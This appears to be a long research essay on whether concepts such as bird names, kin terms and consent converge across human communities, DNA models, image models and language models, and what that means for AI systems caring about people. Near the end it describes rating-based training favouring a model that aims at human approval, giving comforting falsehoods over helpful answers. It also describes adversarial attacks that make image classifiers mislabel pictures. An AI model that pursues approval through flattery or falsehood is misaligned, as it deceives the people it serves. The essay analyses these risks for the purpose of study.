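The computer comparison starts from a dictionary that has already paired the words, whereas ethnobiologists observe the organisms being named. Thompson and colleagues deliberately chose meanings that are easy to translate, which leaves out many of the differences that ethnobiologists and students of kinship look for. If one language has two words where another has one, the dictionary may list both under the same meaning.

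The English and Arabic words for "pig" presumably refer to the same animals, but they align badly. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* reports that the word's nearest neighbours in English and German include foods such as butter and salt, while in Arabic they are all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork.

Kinship terms can look more uniform in this comparison than they are. Languages group relatives differently, but almost any text about families will put the words for parents, children, brothers and aunts near each other. The sample probably adds to this, because it includes only languages with a large enough Wikipedia, and many of the small societies whose kin terms interest anthropologists don't have one.

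Embeddings carry some information about where one word's meaning stops and another's begins. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied Korean and English words for emotions, some of which have no single-word translation in the other language. They created 4,000 embedding spaces for each direction of translation. The words without a translation had weaker nearest neighbours in the other language in 94% of the spaces for Korean words and 97% of those for English words. Given one Korean word with a translation and one without, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 81% of the time. So text can reveal that a language lacks a category, at least where one model has learned both languages, but this does not yet show which cases the category would cover.

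A direct comparison would need both measures for the same languages. Speakers could label several hundred photographs of animals and every position on a family tree, and researchers could calculate how much the words overlap. If this explanation is right, the animal words would overlap more than the kin words, even in languages where the kin words align better in text.

### Which kind of agreement matters

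The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to a claim about extension, meaning which things a word applies to. In the natural latents theorem, two people share a concept if each one's classification determines the other's. If Alice and Bob always agree about which animals are dogs, they share the concept, even if Alice writes about dogs and friendship while Bob writes about dogs and sheep. The convergence gradient is also about which things a word applies to, so the ranking of domains doesn't refute it.

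We can still learn things from relations between words that we can't learn from inventories of names. Two people who agree on which animals are pigs may disagree about whether to eat them. A word's neighbours partly reflect what people expect of the things it names and how they treat them, but they also reflect accidents of vocabulary. For example, "brother" aligns less well between English and Hebrew than we might expect, possibly because the Hebrew word can also mean "hearth".

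Two words can have similar relations to other words in their languages without referring to the same things. Suppose a dictionary paired every male kin term in one language with the matching female term in another, so that "father" went with the word for mother and "uncle" with the word for aunt. The similarities among the kin words should still match fairly well, because a father is related to an uncle much as a mother is to an aunt. The mistake would show up only in comparisons with words outside the kinship system, such as "beard" and "pregnant". Errors in matching real kin terms are usually smaller, but they can matter just as much to the people concerned. If a man leaves his cattle to his "uncles", for example, his father's brother may or may not inherit, depending on whether the word includes him.

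## Neural networks as observers that are not human

Every observer so far has been a person or a model that learned from human text. The Fore and the Tzeltal developed their bird names independently, but they have the same kind of eyes, hear the same range of sounds and are much larger than most of the birds they name. Every community shares these traits, so surveying more communities can't rule out the explanation that people's categories match because the observers are alike. A neural network needn't have any of these traits. It can process an organism's DNA without an image of the organism, and it has no childhood and no need for food.

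The more people shaped a network's training data, the less we learn from its agreement with them. Models of DNA are the best place to begin, because nobody wrote the DNA of a bacterium. Photographs involve more human influence, since people choose what to photograph and often say what a photograph shows. Text consists almost entirely of human categories.

### How Evo 2 represents relatedness

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. They trained its largest version on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and fungi.

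Identifying the kind of organism a sequence comes from should help a model with this task. Most organisms use the same three short sequences to mark the end of a protein-coding stretch, but some single-celled organisms called ciliates use only one. Evo 2 learned the difference, although for ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context. Lineage therefore looks like a good candidate for a natural latent. If it can be inferred from any long stretch of a genome, it meets the redundancy condition, and it should also explain much of what distant stretches have in common.

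Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested whether Evo 2 places related species close together (*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, 2025).

1. Take more than 2,400 species of bacteria from a database that arranges them in an evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them, which reflects how much they differ in 120 genes.
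2. Sample random stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome, about 5% of it in total. Run them through the model and average its internal activity over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch. This gives one embedding per species.
3. Compare the distances between embeddings with the distances on the tree.

The stretches have to be random because the same gene is often nearly identical in two related species. If the same gene were used for both, the embeddings would be similar just because the inputs were.

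The researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between species along these links. The routes were generally longer between more distant relatives. The trend broke down only at the largest distances, which nearly all involved one order of bacteria with very small genomes and no cell walls. The researchers also looked for a ten-dimensional projection of the embeddings in which the similarities would match the evolutionary tree. Distances in this projection had a correlation of 0.98 with evolutionary distance for the species used to fit it, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that had been left out, which is the fairer test. The ten dimensions contain about 70% of the variation among the embeddings, so relatedness is a prominent signal in them.

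An informal attempt to reproduce Goodfire's work got much weaker results. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 for the routes, compared with Goodfire's 0.78, and 0.50 for the projection, even on the species used to fit it. The team had four and a half days and took its 2,458 species from three portions of the training data, which may cover the tree less evenly. The write-up also mentions only five samples per genome. Five stretches of 4,000 letters are far less than 5% of a typical bacterial genome of several million letters, so the averages may have been noisier. Evo 2 probably represents relatedness, but it isn't clear how precisely.

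Evo 2's training data also included some human classification. Later in training, Brixi and colleagues inserted a tag every 131,000 letters into the bacterial and archaeal genomes. Each tag gave the organism's classification from domain to species. The model was not trained to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed, so it could have learned that organisms with similar tags have similar DNA. A simple check would be to repeat Goodfire's measurements on the "base" version of the model, which finished training before the tags were added.

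Even without the tags, we would learn little about folk categories from the result, because biologists built the tree from DNA and villagers have no names for 2,400 species of bacteria. Goodfire's result is evidence that a learner can come to represent ancestry without being explicitly trained to, but not that it would share anyone's concept of a falcon.

Wilson and Kemp's bird names would make a better test. Researchers could calculate the distances between the birds in Evo 2 and add them to the regression alongside body measurements and the evolutionary tree. Evo 2's training data include about 15,000 eukaryotic genomes, and Brixi and colleagues don't describe adding classification tags to those. The evolutionary tree was the worst single predictor of which birds share a name. If distances in Evo 2 predicted shared names equally badly, a model trained on DNA would seem to group birds in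 an orderly way that differs from how people group them.

### Lineage or style

Evo 2 may be tracking something simpler than ancestry, namely how often each short combination of DNA letters appears in a genome. Related species tend to have similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict a species' position in the ten-dimensional projection from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. These frequencies are real features of organisms, partly shaped by how cells repair DNA and how fast they grow. But two distant relatives could also have similar frequencies, and a model that relied on frequencies would group them together. Researchers could test whether Evo 2 does this by looking at close relatives with different frequencies and distant relatives with similar ones.

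The same issue came up with birds, whose build and ancestry usually agree but sometimes don't. A learner that groups bacteria by the style of their DNA would be doing roughly what people do when they group birds by their beaks.

Another DNA model was trained with less use of human categories. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) presents GenomeOcean, which was trained on DNA fragments from lakes, oceans, soils, Antarctic water and human bodies. Nobody had sorted these fragments by species. Wu then used the model's embeddings to cluster DNA fragments from a mixture of ten known microbes. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true species, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would give.

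| Basis for clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| GenomeOcean | 0.86 |
| Frequencies of four-letter combinations | 0.79 |
| Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2 | 0.68 |
| GenomeOcean before training | 0.31 |

Training made a large difference to GenomeOcean, but simple counting did nearly as well, and Evo did worse than counting. The mixture had only ten species, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.86 could easily be different in another mixture.

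Wu also reports that a linear transformation maps GenomeOcean's embeddings closely onto Evo 2's. This is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, since the two models learned from very different collections of DNA. But the embeddings would also match if both models mostly encode letter frequencies. The comparison would be worth repeating after removing everything the frequencies can predict.

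Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, show why this control matters. They compared five DNA models with the frequencies of six-letter combinations on 57 classification tasks. The frequencies beat a small version of Evo 2 on 52 tasks, but another model, NTv3, on only 13. A model trained on an enormous amount of DNA can therefore still give less useful information than a simple count. Most of the tasks concern how genes are switched on and off, so the results don't measure how well the models separate species.

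A model's training data also affects which groups it separates. GENERator, a model trained on eukaryotic DNA, separates random stretches of DNA according to which of six broad groups of eukaryotes they come from. In *GENERator*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the separation became clearer with a larger model and longer stretches, though their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots rather than a score. But GENERator did poorly on the mixture of microbes used to test GenomeOcean, for the same reason that a naturalist who had studied only mammals might do poorly with beetles.

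Protein models seem to do worse. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing ones consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, although they are good at filling in missing parts of a protein. The paper also introduces a rival model trained on 3,000 evolutionary trees, so its researchers had a reason to look for failures. The finding is still plausible, because one protein contains far less evidence about ancestry than thousands of letters from all over a genome. Lineage may be a natural latent of whole genomes but not of single proteins.

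### Photographs of finches

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an image model to distinguish species. It separates species well, but we can't count this as convergence because it was trained on species labels. Structure in the model that the labels didn't specify is more useful evidence.

Gu and colleagues report that the model arranges the species of Darwin's finches in order of beak size, although it was trained only to tell species apart. It also preserves differences between variants of a single species, even though it could have represented all members of the species as identical. These differences lie in directions roughly at right angles to the ones that separate species, and the angles are closer to right angles when the model is trained on more data.

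If the variants are males and females, or adults and young, the second result is relevant to the earlier example of a forest with two species of bird. A model that stores species and sex separately could provide both the concept used by a community with one word for both sexes and the concepts used by a community with separate words for cocks and hens.

The order of the finches is harder to interpret. Beaks are visible in photographs, so the model may have learned to distinguish them from the images alone. But it was also trained on species labels from a classification that biologists based partly on beaks. Researchers could train the same model on the same photographs without the labels and see whether the finches still fall in the same order. It is also easy to find a pattern in one small, famous group after seeing the results, so a fairer test would choose the groups and traits in advance.

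Even without labels, the training photographs would still reflect the choices of the people who took them. People tend to photograph one animal at a time, in daylight, in focus and large enough to recognise. These habits separate the animal from its surroundings and remove a lot of irrelevant variation before training begins. Pictures from automatic cameras in a forest would reduce this influence, because they would include blurred wings, partly visible deer and hours of moving leaves.

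### Categories in language models

Language models learn from people's words, so we would expect them to use "dog" much as people do, but they can still organise the category differently internally. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models trade off compression against meaning. In its example, a person hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The memory leaves out the breed and colour but keeps what the person is likely to need.

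The paper describes its measures as a proxy and doesn't claim that they capture everything about human abstraction. As with kinship terms, two different groupings can also have the same communicative cost. A model could therefore compress as much as people do, and lose as little information, while drawing its boundaries in different places, so we would have to compare the boundaries themselves.

The multilingual studies by Wang and colleagues and by Mathewson don't fill this gap, because they compare one language with another inside a model and don't test whether the model's categories match those of any speakers. If a language model sorts relatives correctly into English "uncles", that shows only that it has learned English. It would be more surprising, and more informative, if a model that had never been trained on kinship terms formed the category "uncle".

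### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they thought the networks were converging on a shared model of the reality behind the data.

One of their main measures was mutual nearest neighbours. They gave a set of pictures to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then found each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. For example, if four of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of an oak have captions among the ten nearest to the oak's caption, the oak scores 0.4. With 1,024 items and k = 10, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023).

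*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the EPFL re-examination mentioned at the start, found that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. This happens for two reasons.

- Width: some measures give a positive score even to unrelated models, and the score grows as embeddings get longer relative to the number of items.
- Depth: researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances of a lucky match, while two with 10 layers give only 100.

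Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and find the best match between layers again. They repeat this many times and take a high threshold c, such as the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If the real score T is above c, the corrected score is

(T − c) / (1 − c),

and otherwise it is zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So more capable models agree more about which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall arrangement or exact distances.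 These correlations show that agreement rises with capability, but not how much agreement there is. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up being local with ignoring distances. The nearest-neighbour measure does both, while the global measures depend on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, agreement on the links still rose with capability. When models also had to agree on the length of each shared link, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. Models therefore seem to converge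 on which things are related, and much less on how far apart they are.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest neighbours. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

For folk categories, the most important kind of agreement is probably about which things are related. In Hunn's model, whether organisms can form a category depends on the order of the distances between them, not on the exact distances. But two models could agree on most of a falcon's neighbours and still draw category boundaries differently, so that only one groups the falcon with the kites.

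*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, a philosophical puzzle about what a representation refers to. Suppose something in a mind responds both to horses and to cows seen in bad light. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent horses-or-dimly-lit-cows and always be right. Measuring what it varies with won't settle which. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. The two senses of "parent" raise a similar problem, since two models could agree on every ordinary family in the test set and still have different concepts of a parent.

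### Do models agree because people made their data?

Gröger and colleagues followed Huh's procedure and used pictures and captions from a collection based on Wikipedia. People chose the subjects and pictures and wrote the captions. Models trained on photographs and models trained on text have no sense organ in common, but people made both kinds of data, mostly about things people can see and care about. The models may agree because they learned from data made by the same species. If so, their agreement is another version of the shared-observer explanation and doesn't show what a learner with non-human data would do.

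One experiment seems to support this objection. Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained five models on English Wikipedia and ten on plant DNA, five for each of two ways of dividing the DNA into chunks. All the models had the same size and amount of training, and those within each set of five differed only in their random starting values. On average, two text models shared about seven of the ten nearest neighbours of each word or word fragment, while two DNA models shared slightly fewer than six of the ten for each chunk.

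So models agreed more where people had already divided the world into words. But Rochkoulets and colleagues attribute this to DNA being much harder to predict. If a model guesses evenly among its 4,096 possible chunks, its predictions contain no information, and the most they can contain is 12 bits. The text models' predictions were more than 10 bits away from even guessing, while the DNA models' were about 3 bits away with one way of dividing the DNA and less than 1 with the other. With so little to learn from each prediction, the DNA models could easily come to disagree.

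The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the human data were also the predictable data. Training matched models on predictable data that people didn't write, such as tide and temperature records, would help separate them. If those models agreed as well as the text models, human authorship wouldn't be necessary for agreement. The experiment also doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because it compared six-letter chunks of DNA rather than species. Models could disagree about those chunks and still agree that two bacteria are related.

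The best reply to the objection is that the data people produce are still about the world. Two families of image models in Gröger's test, MAE and DINOv2, learn from pictures without captions or labels. If captions grouped things arbitrarily, we would not expect a model trained only on pictures to group them the same way as a model trained only on text. So where such models do agree, their agreement must depend partly on the things in the pictures. The DNA model GenomeOcean also supports this reply, because it separated microbes fairly well without any human description of them.

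This reply is reasonable for living kinds, although letter frequencies may explain much of the DNA evidence. It doesn't help much with social kinds. No model in these studies learned about families or ethnic groups except from human text and pictures, so nobody can say whether a model would have found those categories without that material.

Shared data is also less of a problem if we only want to predict the AI systems that companies actually build. Those systems do learn from human text, and will probably learn "cousin" and "consent" from it, whether or not any other learner would have invented them. The objection then becomes a worry about unusual cases. Text about ordinary situations may leave the boundary of a concept undecided, and if the rest of the world doesn't fix it either, two systems that agree about every common case could differ on the rare ones. (Whether a system that has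 a concept also cares about what it picks out is a separate question.)

### How to test the convergence gradient in machines

None of these studies tests the convergence gradient directly. The DNA studies include only living things, the tests of the Platonic hypothesis don't compare living kinds with social ones, and the multilingual studies use only text. A direct test would have to compare living and social kinds and vary how much of the data came from people.

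1. Choose 200 local bird species and 200 people from a few villages. Ask speakers of several languages to name each bird, and to say what each villager would call each of the others.
2. Train one set of models on data without names. For birds, this could be DNA, sound recordings and body measurements. For people, it could be records of who gives birth to whom, lives with whom, feeds whom and inherits from whom.
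3. Train a second set on text, with separate models for separate languages.
4. Cluster the birds, and the pairs of relatives, by each model's embeddings, and compare the clusters with each community's words.
5. Run the same comparison with untrained models and with simple counts, such as letter frequencies in DNA or the number of nights two people spend in the same house.

The adjusted Rand index would work for the fourth step, but it treats kinship harshly. Take the father and the two uncles again. English and the Iroquois pattern each put two of the three men together, so by chance they would choose the same pair a third of the time. They never do, which gives

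(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

This is worse than chance, although anyone who knows the family tree can translate between the two. The study would therefore also need to check whether a simple rule applied to a model's embeddings can reproduce each community's words for new families. A flexible enough rule can reproduce almost any grouping, so the researchers should also try it on the missing fifth one, which puts the father with the mother's brother. If the rule reproduced that grouping just as easily, the embeddings would contain the information needed for kinship terms without favoring the combinations humans use.

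The raw scores would also need a common scale. Suppose two communities score 0.9 against each other on birds and 0.4 on relatives, and a model scores 0.45 and 0.2 against them. The model agrees with people less about relatives than about birds, as the gradient predicts. But its score is half the human score in both domains, so being a machine has reduced its agreement with people by the same proportion in each.

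If the world fixes living kinds more firmly than social ones, the difference between birds and relatives should be large for the models that never saw names. If human text passes on both kinds of category, the difference should be smaller for the text models and might disappear. Researchers could start on the birds soon, since body measurements and good lists of names in several languages already exist. The kinship half would take years of fieldwork, and some families would reasonably refuse to let anyone record where they sleep.

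## From shared categories to care for humans

Caring for someone takes several concepts, some much more social than others. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help treat an unconscious man. The system has to recognise him as a human being and judge whether he would be better off without his injured leg. It also has to identify who can consent to the operation for him, perhaps his wife, his adoptive mother or his mother's brother. The convergence gradient has different implications for each task.

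### What care requires

Human beings should be the easiest to pick out, because they are a living kind with no very close living relatives. A face, a voice or a sample of DNA is almost always enough to identify one, so "human" comes close to being a natural latent. The Torguuds and Kazakhs who disagreed about which ethnic group an adopted girl belonged to showed no sign of doubting that she was human.

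The biological category doesn't settle everything, though. A DNA test gives the same answer for the patient, his corpse and a dish of his cells. A system can also recognise every human and still misjudge how much they matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against rushing to build superhuman AI. They imagine an AI that counts all life forms almost equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. This AI could still correctly identify which animals are human.

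What is good or bad for people is partly biological. A vet can tell that a dog is starving without sharing any customs with it, and a system with enough medical records could probably learn the same about us. But an insult may ruin one person and mean nothing to another. Even a word as physical as "contaminate" depends on what somebody wants, since salt contaminates a well but not a soup. The studies of folk categories hardly help here, because fieldworkers mostly collected words for organisms, relatives and groups of people, and not for harms. Leaving out one good thing could also be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a system that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. (They don't expect this to happen. The example shows how badly a near miss could turn out.)

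The gradient matters most for consent and social ties. Languages group relatives differently, and even where two languages both distinguish a mother's brother from other relatives, his duties may be quite different. We might expect societies to differ in the same way about who is old enough to consent, or whether a husband may answer for his wife. But this is an extrapolation, because none of the research on kin terms or ethnic groups tested concepts of consent.

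The hospital's system needs the concept of consent that applies to this patient, which need not be one that all societies share. Variation between societies is a serious problem for a system that applies one idea of the family everywhere, but a smaller one for a system that learns local rules, as a good doctor from abroad does. Local rules are less help when people within a society dispute them. In the Indian study of caste, upper-caste and low-caste adults knew the same system but disagreed about what belonging to a caste involved.

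### Trees, justice and the things people value

The commenter on Wentworth's 2021 project post who thought "trees" a more likely natural abstraction than "justice" argued that another mind can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on what it refers to, rather than on our evolution, our culture or how our brains work. Justice may have a simple core that game theory describes. But the human version probably also depends on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents, so another mind would be unlikely to arrive at it by choosing from a small set of options.

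The commenter also suggested that values matter more when a summary has to leave things out. A program can compress a photograph without losing anything, and without any information about what the viewer cares about. But if it has to discard half the detail, it must give some things, such as faces, priority over others, such as wallpaper. Nobody can summarise a society without losing a great deal, so concepts of social life may depend more on the interests of whoever forms them.

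Wentworth makes a different distinction, between the things people value and human values themselves. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* he gives his friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime as examples of things he values. He thinks such things are probably natural abstractions, and in one comment he gave this a probability of at least 85%. He is less sure that human values are natural, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures. For example, two villages could agree about who is hungry and who owns a goat, but disagree about whether the hungry man may take it.

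Wentworth's line differs from the one between physical and social kinds, because the things he values include friends, and most people would add families and promises. If social categories do vary more across cultures, some of the things people value may be less natural than trees, and that variation would be a reason for doubt about them too. A probability of 85% seems more reasonable for trees than for consent.

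Wentworth returned to both subjects in 2025. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* argues that "goodness" and "human values" don't match as people use the words, so a system that had learned one might not have learned the other. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes how he hopes to use natural abstractions. Researchers would learn to read an AI system's internal concepts, look among them for a good target, and redirect the system's planning towards it. The plan could work even if many human concepts weren't natural, as long as one suitable target was. A commenter objected that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may be less natural for AI systems than for humans.

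### The origins of kindness

Soares doubts that AI systems would come to care about people even if developers rewarded them for being kind. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues that human kindness depends on accidents of our history. Our kind ancestors had more children, presumably because other people trusted them and made alliances with them. But a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read could also earn trust. Kindness also comes in many versions, which differ in how far someone adopts another person's goals, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice.

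Empathy may be another accident. Soares thinks people probably use much the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's supplement, gives the example of wincing when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. An AI system has no toes and has to learn about human pain from the outside, so it might predict the pain accurately without having any reaction like a wince.

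Soares also worries about what happens when a system examines its own goals. It might notice that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people far away, and remove the inconsistency by dropping the kindness. He admits his specific examples are implausible, but uses them to show how much could depend on small details.

One reader replied that the history matters less than Soares suggests, because someone who wanted to copy human kindness would need to understand how it works now, not how it evolved. Wentworth replied that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though he wasn't very confident of this. He accepted that these two may be natural only in an environment composed mainly of human minds. He treats the question as empirical and hopes researchers can answer it before anyone builds fully superhuman AI.

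Soares's argument is mainly about motives, so Wentworth's reply about concepts only partly addresses it. The argument could be right even if AI systems shared all our categories. Wentworth's concession also matters less for the systems that companies build, because the environment they learn from is largely human writing.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since added culture to the list of accidents. They say that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status, helped end most slavery, and they conclude that our moral development was more fragile than we would like to believe. This is an argument about moral weight, since a person could recognise slaves as human and still defend slavery. But history happened only once, so we can't tell how many other routes might have led to the same result.

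### Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

The folk-category evidence is more relevant to whether the world fixes a concept, so that almost any learner would form it, or leaves it open. Suppose two human communities agree about a concept 95% of the time if the world fixes it, and still agree 80% of the time if the world leaves it open, because they share senses and brains. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are invented. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the world fixes the concept, divided by its probability if the world leaves it open. The last column starts from a 50% chance that the world fixes the concept.

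| Result | World fixes it | World leaves it open | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the world fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities agree | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Communities disagree | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |

The agreement between Tzeltal speakers and zoologists about vertebrates is only weak evidence that an AI system with different senses would agree with them too. Such agreement barely changes the odds, although disagreement would cut them to a quarter.

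Surveying more communities helps less than we might expect, because people everywhere have the same kind of brain and so the comparisons aren't independent. If a hundred comparisons were independent and all showed agreement, their ratios would multiply to about 29 million. Without independence, the combined ratio could be close to that of a single comparison.

Disagreement is strong evidence only if the people who disagree have seen much the same things, and speakers of English and of an Iroquois-type language may not have. Suppose communities with different customs disagree 60% of the time if the world, including their customs, fixes the concept, and 75% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so their disagreement is about as weak as the evidence from agreement. Much of the variation in kin terms may be similarly weak evidence.

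The party in Mongolia is better evidence. The old and young Kazakh men lived in the same district and followed much the same customs, but they disagreed about whether the adopted girl was a Kazakh. So the facts probably don't settle whether the word "Kazakh" applies in cases like hers, and an AI system that had observed the whole district could reasonably call her a Kazakh or not.

If an AI system had learned independently, its agreement with people would be stronger evidence that different minds share concepts than agreement from another human community. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current systems haven't learned independently, because they converge on the human-scale world as our instruments and theories present it. A model that learned a concept from our text would be about as likely to agree with us whether or not different minds tend to form that concept on their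 own, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### Learning social concepts from text

If AI systems learn a concept from us, it matters less whether the world fixes that concept. Companies train language models to predict human text, and people's social concepts affect what happens in that text. A model will struggle to predict how a trial ends unless it has learned what the court counts as consent, or to predict what a character in a novel does after a friend breaks a promise unless it has learned what a promise is. A model can need these concepts even if they aren't natural. One commenter compared human values to the shape of a human body. Most aliens would never think of that shape on their own, but any that dealt with people would soon have a concept of it.

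People write about cousins and promises far more often than about most species of bird, so a language model may well learn the social concepts better. This is a serious problem for the prediction that AI systems will lack the concepts that care requires. A model's mistakes may depend less on whether a concept is social or biological than on which societies have published a lot of text, since its training data will contain much more about the uncles of English speakers than about those of Lumasaaba speakers.

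The AI safety researcher known as davidad goes further. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* quotes him as accepting that a system could in principle have strategic ability without moral ability, or the reverse, but thinking that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts. In *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether there is a natural abstraction of good, davidad proposes that somewhere between the ability levels of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he now thinks that some systems would more likely than not remain beneficial as they reflected on and improved themselves. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes the more modest claim that we can now convey to a computer what our words mean and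 what we prefer.

The modest claim seems largely right for everyday requests. Davidad's is much harder to establish, because a model that had only learned what people usually call good would behave the same way in most conversations. Image classifiers show how misleading agreement on ordinary cases can be. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes classifiers that recognise an apple much as people do, but confidently label it a toaster after changes people can barely notice. Training the classifiers on each picture at several resolutions made them much harder to fool. Attacks then had to make changes people could understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so it looked more like a mountain.

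Researchers could try something similar with consent. They could make small changes to a story until a model gave a different answer about whether someone had consented, then ask people whether the changes should matter. If people saw no relevant difference between the two versions, the model's concept of consent would differ somewhat from ours.

### Knowing what consent is and caring about it

Even a system with exactly our concept of consent might not respect it. A successful con artist understands trust well and uses that understanding to exploit people. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* made the same point about moral concepts in general. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless by instinct, but they have concepts of both. They use these concepts to categorise the world, but their instincts determine what they want to do.

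Yudkowsky and Soares reply similarly in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the supplement. They accept that human data makes concepts such as kindness more prominent in an AI system's thinking, but deny that the system will therefore pursue kindness as we mean it. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* adds that being one person takes different machinery from predicting many people. A model that predicts text has to be able to write the con artist's lines as well as the victim's. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* kind notes that models trained only to predict text show about as wide a range of kindness as people do on the internet, depending on the prompt.

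Companies then train their models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this could teach a model to aim at the wrong concept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people rate 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 30 of them prefer a comforting falsehood to the answer that would have helped them. A model that aims at what is good for people will match 970 of the ratings, while one that aims at people's approval will match all 1,000. If a model has both concepts, this training favours approval, so learning more human concepts also increases the number of wrong goals that training could give a model.

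Wentworth also thinks having the concept isn't enough. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that a system has to connect its own goals to the concepts people use, not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts". For example, a historian can know exactly what duellists meant by honour without valuing it as they did.

Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* disagreed about whether anyone could do this wiring. One noted that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, so it may be fairly easy to redirect a mind's ability to plan. Another agreed that this might work for ten minutes but doubted that it would last. He imagined editing a clever person, alone on a desert island for 50 years, to spend much of that time on one mathematical problem. Sooner or later they will ask why they are working on it, and an edit that stopped them asking would probably also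 damage their ability to do mathematics. An AI system might be easier to edit than a person, but it would have to keep its new goal through changes that nobody could foresee.

Developers are already trying to supply the motive as well as the concept. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company favours "genuine care and ethical motivation" over strict rules. If a model behaves kindly, that is some evidence that the approach works, as it would be with a person. But we can't tell from ordinary conversations whether a model wants what is good for people or wants their approval, because it would usually say the same things either way. A better test would be what the hospital's system tells the man about his leg when he wakes up, if the truth is likely to earn it a bad rating.
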